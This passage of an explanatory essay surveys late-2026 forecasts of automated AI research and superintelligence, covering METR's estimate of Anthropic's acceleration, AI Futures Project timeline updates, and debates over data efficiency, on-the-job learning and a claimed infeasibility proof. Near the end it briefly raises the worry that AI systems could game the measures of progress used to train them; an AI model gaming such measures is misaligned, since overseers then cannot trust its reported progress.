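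3. **Improving without people.** The AI researchers build better AI researchers, and may eventually produce AI that matches top experts in every field and then superintelligence.

In the third stage, better research taste lets the company learn more from each experiment, which helps it build AI with still better taste. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each new gain takes more research. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. Otherwise, the acceleration fades and the company has to wait for more compute.

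Nobody knows the correct values for most of these quantities, so the forecasters give each one a range, run the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges, and look at the spread of dates. Some simulated companies go from a SAR to superintelligence within months, while others need years of additional compute. The forecasters say that many of the ranges are intuitive guesses, and they adjust the final dates by judgment.

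The original model used METR's time horizons to calculate when an AC would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added an approach they prefer, based on "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Uplift is 1 if AI has no effect, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when an AC arrives. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

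This method is less sensitive to the target than time horizons are. Raising the uplift needed for an AC from 20 to 32, the full model's median value, adds only three and a half months. But it is very sensitive to the current uplift, which nobody has measured well:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Arrival of an AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
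| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff in April | September 2027 |

METR thought its figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The survey's figure may be too high, since programmers in an earlier study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Todd also cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the true increase in productivity was about 1.6-fold.

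### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November 2026 after eleven weeks of work, is an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up an actual company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff examined Anthropic's data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, as Chan and Huamani (2026) also report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

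METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

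METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

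The index is public, but readers can't check most of METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

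A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI was helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. (She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.)

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.
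2. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To sustain the new pace for months, the speed-up in labour has to keep growing, and may now be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from their internal models. This is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate, but both numbers are rough. If experiments depend more on compute than she assumes, the necessary speed-up in labour is even larger and harder to believe.

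### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project responded within a week with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It estimated that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which is roughly 80 percent of the extra speed on the index. All the forecasters now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI) before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

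They reached the date for a SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on which research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

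The earliest date, February, deserves the least trust. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent in the August version of the model, so the date comes from simulations that the forecasters had considered very unlikely. If the model's structure is wrong, those simulations may match November's figure by accident and predict later progress poorly. The date also moves later if the forecasters keep only simulations that had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

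Much of the surprise comes from the August inputs. If coding uplift was 2 in August and uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, uplift would have been only about 2.5 in November. Cotra's first two steps imply that research labour must be about four to six times as productive to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold. Greenblatt's estimate of this multiple for all research labour, one of the figures Kokotajlo drew on, was 1.7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. So either AI was much more useful inside Anthropic than outsiders had thought, or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's parameters and structure, but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

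They have moved their dates in both directions before. The model behind "AI 2027", published in April 2025, gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than an AC. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later, mainly because its builders had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. After that the dates came closer again. These are the medians for an AC:

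| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecasts changed in early 2026 partly because of new evidence and partly because of judgment. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's faster trend and newly tested models. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would need, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date about six months closer.

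A group that revises its dates in both directions is at least responding to evidence. Still, a forecast that moved three to five years because the group rebuilt its model can't be precise to within a few months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the actual pace of progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the pace in "AI 2027". In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, and neither alone is a good test of whether the scenario is coming true.

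### Guessing where the target is

Critics of time horizons object that nobody knows what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project accepts this criticism, which is partly why it added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for an AC, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for greater confidence.

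The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same forecasters chose the target for each method, and they admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards values that confirmed their existing views. They mostly avoided looking at the results first, but Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing his uplift figures. The target for the revenue method is also a guess, since no particular level of revenue corresponds to replacing a company's programmers.

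### Tasks that are easy to check

AI is much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50 percent horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon is a third to half as long as on METR's.

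METR's November update included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

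A forecaster could reply that harder tasks only delay the date. A 20-fold difference in horizon is 4.3 doublings. If horizons on work that needs judgment double every 3.6 months, as the others do, they will reach today's best results in about 16 months. Models also show early signs of progress in research taste. Brendan Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing research directions.

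But those tasks had checkable answers too, and the reply assumes equal growth, which is the point in dispute. Horizons on work that a computer can't grade might grow more slowly, because reinforcement learning is less suited to such work. Designing evaluations is also part of AI research, and a SAR that couldn't do it would leave the company dependent on people. This objection casts more doubt on the forecasts for SAR and TED-AI than on those for AC.

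### The slowest step

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, and on the strictest view they achieve little unless compute also grows faster. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings rule out this view, because the pace of progress had roughly doubled while the growth of compute had not sped up. He thinks a shortage of compute could still slow progress later. He became much more confident that companies would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating until superintelligence. Without that acceleration, he expects automated research to make AI progress two or three times as fast.

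His argument depends on which compute one counts. METR was confident about training compute, but researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became faster would want to give them more chips in proportion. Using a formula of Greenblatt's, he takes software progress to be proportional to

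labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If labour and compute both quadruple, software progress becomes four times as fast. Quadrupling labour alone would make it 2.1 times as fast, and quadrupling compute alone 1.9 times. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra compute is counted.

AI would still have contributed a great deal, and would also be the reason the extra chips were worth buying. But a company can't keep quadrupling its experimental compute whenever its researchers speed up. If Tadepalli is right, simply extending the past year's acceleration would overestimate what additional AI labour could do by itself.

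### One company's index

Anthropic may also have been catching up with a change that had already happened elsewhere. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the user nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models accounted for the rough doubling in the pace of progress that came with reasoning models in 2024, while Anthropic's did not speed up in this way until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a further doubling, the best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, and they aren't. Each company's pace seems to have doubled once, so Anthropic's acceleration could be the delayed effect of training reasoning models on a large scale.

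Other data are consistent with this. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did.

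The shape of the trend is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's large Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted quite well. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models on METR's chart rule out the simplest version of this idea, a jump with no change in the growth rate afterwards. It remains unclear how much of the change in growth rate came from AI.

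METR partly answers nostalgebraist by accepting that factors other than AI probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but it claims that AI is now the main reason the acceleration has continued. The evidence for that claim is redacted, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment or wait. If AI assistance is the main cause, other companies whose staff use equally good models should speed up too, whereas Anthropic's lead in speed should shrink if it was only catching up.

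### Longer forecasts

Many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report, though not as much as the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and warns that small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can change the forecast date substantially. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). In December 2025, before these revisions, the AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2030.

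The researcher Ege Erdil gave a later date, a median of 2040 for full automation, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. That date doesn't directly contradict a SAR in 2027, because AI could take over research at one company long before the rest of the economy's work. Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree more clearly about the next few years. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project's lowest figure for TED-AI is 35 percent, with a deadline a year earlier.

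## Whether current methods can go beyond the best humans

The last premise of the scaling argument is that current methods lack nothing essential for expert-level work. Otherwise, more compute would not take AI past the top experts. Critics doubt this premise because models learn from human text, because reinforcement learning needs answers that somebody can check, and because models stop learning once they are in use. One group of researchers also believes it has proved that the goal is out of reach.

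### What counts as a current method

In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, about three quarters of the AI researchers who responded thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. At the time, "current approaches" mostly meant language models improved by pretraining larger networks on more text. Reasoning models were new, and few people had used an agent that could work alone for hours. The respondents were therefore doubting methods that companies have since changed a good deal. They may also have thought that AGI was possible by some other method.

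In the same year, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind used a much broader definition. In their safety plan, they assume that developers will stay within the "current paradigm", which covers more compute and data, learning and search as ways of using them, better algorithms, and tools and agent software. Their two examples of a different paradigm are systems that hardly learn and computer emulations of human brains. A model with a new kind of memory that kept learning after its release would presumably still belong to the current paradigm, though many of the AAAI's respondents might have called it a new approach.

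DeepMind defines the current paradigm broadly enough to include nearly any learning algorithm that someone might invent, and under that definition it is hard to deny that current methods can go beyond the best humans. A narrower definition would count only pretraining, but companies stopped relying on pretraining alone in 2024. People who disagree about whether current methods are enough may therefore be disagreeing about how large a change is needed and how soon someone will find it.

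### Learning from people who know less

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict how likely each possible next word is in human writing. A model that did this perfectly would write as people do, mistakes included. That seems to imply the model could be no better than the people who wrote the text.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this claim. Suppose several experts answer the same questions and a model perfectly learns the mixture of their answers. If the model answers by drawing at random from that mixture, its average score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them.

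But developers can make a model choose its answers differently. If the model gives an answer probability p, they can have it choose that answer with a probability proportional to

p^(1/T)

where T is called the temperature. A temperature of 1 reproduces the mixture, and a lower one favours the most common answer. Suppose that 40 percent of players find the best move in a chess position, while the other 60 percent are split equally among three mistakes. The model plays the best move 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 57 percent at 0.5 and more than 99 percent at 0.1. In effect it takes a vote, and the players' different mistakes cancel out.

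Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from the chess website Lichess. They trained each model only on games between players below a certain rating, and gave it the moves as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, probably ones where a weak player might make a serious mistake.

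A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players' moves are too similar for a vote to help, and found that moves in common positions varied less in this model's training games. A vote can also make play worse. If 40 percent of players make the same mistake and only 20 percent find the best move, a model at a temperature of 0.1 will play the best move about once in a thousand attempts. Zhang and colleagues write that their experiment shows that a model can remove errors, but gives no evidence that it can find solutions no human expert could devise.

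Voting may matter more for breadth. They also proved that a model can beat each of its teachers if the teachers are good at different questions and guess at the rest. On each question, the guesses are split among different answers, so the informed answer gets the most votes. Such a model would resemble the composite of many specialists that some definitions of AGI require, but in each field it would only match the best specialist.

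Another problem with the argument for a human ceiling is that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Someone who writes "2,021,027 = 1,009 × 2,003" only has to multiply two numbers, but a model that predicts the line from left to right has to find the factors. A scientist reports the result of an experiment after seeing it, while a model has to work it out from the description of the method. Predicting such passages perfectly would take abilities that their writers lacked, so the best possible score in pretraining is well above human level. But pretraining may not produce those abilities, because such passages are rare and a model can predict text well on average while getting most of them wrong.

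Reinforcement learning is a better answer to the objection because it doesn't need a human example, as DeepMind's self-taught board-game programs showed. Language models have also gone beyond their human examples, since AI found proofs in 2026 that nobody had written down.

DeepMind's safety plan assumes that there is "no human ceiling", meaning that AI won't stop improving at a task once it matches the most capable human. Shah and colleagues give three reasons:

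- **Past cases:** AI has already passed the best humans at several tasks. In 2024 the top chess program had a rating of 3643, while the highest any person has reached is 2882. A gap that large means the program should take 98.8 percent of the points.
- **Growing generality:** A single system can now do many kinds of work, so they expect AI to pass the best humans at more tasks. OpenAI's o1, for example, did better than 89 percent of competitors at programming contests and was more accurate than people with PhDs on a science test.
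- **No known barrier:** They looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the level of the best human, and found none.

They call the third reason "somewhat anecdotal", but it is fairly convincing. The best human's ability depends on the size of the skull and the length of a life, among other things, and a machine need not have the same limits. The assumption still allows for AI to level off below the best humans at some tasks. The past cases are also mostly tasks with a clear result, such as a won game or a protein structure that a laboratory can measure.

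### Work that nobody can grade quickly

Reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond the people it learns from when the grade doesn't depend on their judgment. If a panel of editors grades a model's essays, training will favour whatever the editors like, including things they are wrong to like. The model may learn to write better than any of them, because recognising a good essay is easier than writing one, but it is unlikely to learn a kind of excellence they can't recognise.

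Slow results are a separate problem. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel points out that a common training method has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. A thousand attempts at a mathematics exercise may take minutes. If the task is to choose a company's strategy, and the results take five years to appear, a thousand attempts would require a thousand companies. In a podcast episode from the same month, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, discussed how it can take a century to confirm that a new concept was a breakthrough.

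Companies partly get around this by paying experts to write model answers and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and cites job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or to write realistic legal reviews of company mergers. Firms that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year. Rubrics make judgment easier to train, but they include only the criteria that experts could put into words.

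Companies would need fewer experts if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work. There is some evidence that they do. Patel (2026) notes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that developers first got reasoning models to work on school mathematics and simple programming, and that people now find them useful in many other fields. The o1 result on the science test fits this account, although that test also had definite answers.

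Other evidence suggests that little carries over. In June 2025, Patel gave language models five out of ten for tidying up interview transcripts, choosing clips to publish and helping to write essays. These tasks are short and involve only language, so neither their length nor a lack of similar text explains the poor results. Models have improved a lot since then, but in November 2026 Patel said that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics and still couldn't be his video editor. METR got a similar result that month when it tested models on designing AI evaluations for its staff, who found none of them useful.

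Training on checkable tasks therefore seems to help with other work, but much less than it helps with the tasks themselves.

### Learning on the job

Patel's main objection in 2025 was that language models don't get better with practice. In an essay that June, he argued that people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). A model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use, so on its hundredth day it has no more information about an employer than on its first, except what someone provides.

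In Patel's comparison, users have to teach a language model roughly as if they were teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play and makes a mistake, and the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play without having practised. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

Models can learn a little within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph in an essay he was drafting with a model, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but only until the session ended. Some programming tools try to prevent this loss by summarising long sessions. Patel found that one of them would undo a change that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

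He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it could learn any office job as easily as a person does. He thought that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that the difference between people and models is one of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but it is improving at both. Another commenter, who helped write "AI 2027", gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028. He described a gradual route in which a company retrains its model on the work it has just done, at first every week and later every day.

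Retraining like this might be enough for a large company with thousands of similar cases a day. It would help less with what a new employee learns from a single remark by the boss. In 2025 Shah and colleagues, who don't think AI is limited to human ability, cited Ajeya Cotra's earlier judgment that AI would probably lag well behind people for a long time at learning how to learn, which includes learning from the text it is given. They also suggested that very powerful reasoning during use might need significant changes to network design.

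Several well-known researchers made related criticisms that autumn, but they disagreed about what was missing:

- **Richard Sutton**, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued on Patel's podcast in September 2025 that language models were a dead end. They learn to predict what a person would say, he said, and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions.
- **Andrej Karpathy**, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in October that agents would take about a decade to mature. According to Willison, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he meant agents that someone could hire like an employee or an intern.
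- **Ilya Sutskever**, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He found it confusing that they did so well on hard tests while having so little economic effect, and thought the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research.
- **Yann LeCun**, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said repeatedly in 2025 that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI. He wanted systems that learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data, and use that knowledge to plan.

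Sutton's criticism is surprising because supporters of scaling often quote his 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods which make use of computation have proved the most effective "by a large margin". Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a strong reading of the lesson, that scale is all anyone needs, from a weaker one, that methods based on human knowledge have tended to lose to methods based on computation. Language models don't fit the weaker reading neatly, because they use enormous amounts of computation to absorb human knowledge.

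Progress in 2026 has weakened some of these criticisms. Models that generalise badly have still outdone every mathematician on certain problems. Less than a year after Karpathy's prediction, OpenAI announced an automated research intern. But OpenAI's definition covers clearly specified work under human direction and doesn't require the intern to learn on the job, so Karpathy could reasonably say it isn't the kind of intern he had in mind.

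### How much data a person needs

People also learn from far less data. If a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day, they take in about 210 million words by the age of 18. Patel estimates in a June 2026 essay that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, or roughly 50,000 to a million times as much.

A common reply is that evolution has already done most of our training. Patel answers that a person can't be born with the equivalent of a trained model, because the human genome contains only about three gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution supplied something more like the settings and goals for learning. Another reply is that people also learn from what they see and touch, which raises the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf miss much of this data and are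 just as intelligent.

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so a third reply is that models will catch up as they approach the size of a brain. The 2022 scaling law gives a way to check this. Loss above the minimum is the sum of a size term, A/N^a, and a data term, B/D^b. If a developer has divided compute in the best way between the two, the size term is b/a times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it can reach the same loss with less data, by a factor of

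(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. On these figures, no increase in size can close a gap of many thousandfold. The calculation extrapolates the law far beyond any tested model, but the conclusion would change only if the law were very wrong.

Comparing a model's training data with one person's is somewhat unfair to the model, which learns many more subjects. Suppose that the training text covers 1,000 professions, and that one person in each has taken in 200 million words, with no overlap. Together they have taken in 200 billion words, so a model trained on 20 trillion tokens has used about 100 times as much data as they have, compared with 100,000 times as much as one person. Breadth doesn't explain the whole gap, though. An educated person can pick up another programming language without a hundred teachers, while companies still hire hundreds of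 experts to teach a fully pretrained model a new skill.

Inefficient learning doesn't always matter commercially. No person has time to read every public computer program before writing one, but a company can train a model on all of them and spread the cost over billions of uses. This works well for common tasks, such as preparing a standard set of accounts, because the developer can train the model on them in advance, but badly for problems that come up only once or at only one firm. In June, Patel thought even software engineers faced such problems daily, and was willing to bet that demand for software engineers would be higher in 2028.

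### Patel's change of mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought it could come as early as 2027. He wrote that earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was probably most of a decade away.

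He has not withdrawn his objection about learning. Later that month he said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, and that its lack of basic learning abilities limited its usefulness. He now thinks that AI can do AI research despite this, and that automated researchers will then find better ways for AI to learn. He expects them to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

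He found progress in mathematics most persuasive. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. He also cites signs that AI is already speeding up research. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

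Patel's essay quotes an objection from Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find important new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities much less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so inventing group theory matters more to them than settling a long list of conjectures. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes its models better, even if nobody can explain why. Patel thinks persistence and the ability to connect known ideas would help a lot there. He cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who believes people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

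A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is defining a measure of progress that AI can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as a model's loss on text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. A more ambitious one is whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These are reasonable measures of general learning ability, but you can't tell much from loss about which abilities a model has. And a company that trained models on thousands of games could make them faster at mastering new games without making them better at learning anything else.

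Data may be a bigger obstacle. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Patel argues that this supports his view, because most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic data, which AI researchers can do without knowing about other fields. That may be true of pretraining, but for particular professional skills, his own June essay describes companies paying large numbers of outside experts, whose role an automated AI researcher couldn't simply take over.

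Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts much of the evidence but doesn't expect progress towards general superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large groups of chips. He thinks this would make experiments much easier but wouldn't make the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, companies could improve today's kind of model very quickly without building one that learns as people do.

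The evidence supports Patel's forecast for AI research better than his forecast for every other field. The second forecast depends on automated researchers solving human-like learning through fast experiments with measurable results, and nobody knows whether the problem can be solved that way. Video games may provide an early sign. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, who expects full automation much later than Patel does, predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop. The important measurement will be how much practice the AI needs.

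### A proof that human-like AI is infeasible

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any machine learning method, including methods not yet invented. They argue that if she can't succeed, real engineers with worse data can't either.

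Dr Ingenia's data consists of situations paired with what a person did in each. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation. The fraction is the chance that a random guess succeeds, which is 10 percent if 10 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like. The program must beat guessing by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as the problem size n grows, but not too quickly. This is a very weak requirement, and Dr Ingenia only needs a reasonable chance of finding such a program.

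The proof relates her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone receives examples with yes-or-no answers from an unknown source. Either a short program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to decide which. Researchers already knew this problem was intractable. A method that could learn from any source would solve it, because one could run the method and check whether the resulting program beat a coin toss. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia's task is NP-hard, which means that no method can solve it in a practical amount of time as n grows, unless the unproved conjecture that P does not equal NP is false.

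Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. Dr Ingenia needs a method that learns from human behaviour, but the proof considers a method that can learn from every source whose examples a computer can generate efficiently. Some of these sources work like encryption, producing answers that look random to anyone without the key. Learning from all of them may be impossible even if learning from people is possible, because human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves.

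If the proof were sound, the same steps would also show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, which they learned to do more than a decade ago. The proof would even show that a computer can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, because it doesn't use any fact about human behaviour and its steps would be the same if the word "behaviour" were replaced with "brightness".

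Someone could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are impossible to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because human working memory is small. They use pen and paper for long calculations, and if the data includes what they write down, the calculations become easier to learn. If the data omits those steps, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason, like predicting a coded message without seeing the key. A repaired proof would also have to account for learning methods that suit particular kinds of data. Certain networks learn images easily because of their design, and another design might suit human behaviour equally well.

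Guerzhoy's objection shows that the published proof fails, though he doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-like AI is feasible. Experience also counts against the proof's conclusion, because language models already respond sensibly to a huge range of situations far more often than guessing would allow. This doesn't strictly contradict a theorem about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but it suggests that human behaviour is much easier to learn from than the worst cases the proof relies on.

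Even a sound version of the proof would apply only to AI that behaves like a person. An AI could outperform the best experts without behaving like a person, just as a chess program can beat every grandmaster without playing the moves a grandmaster would.
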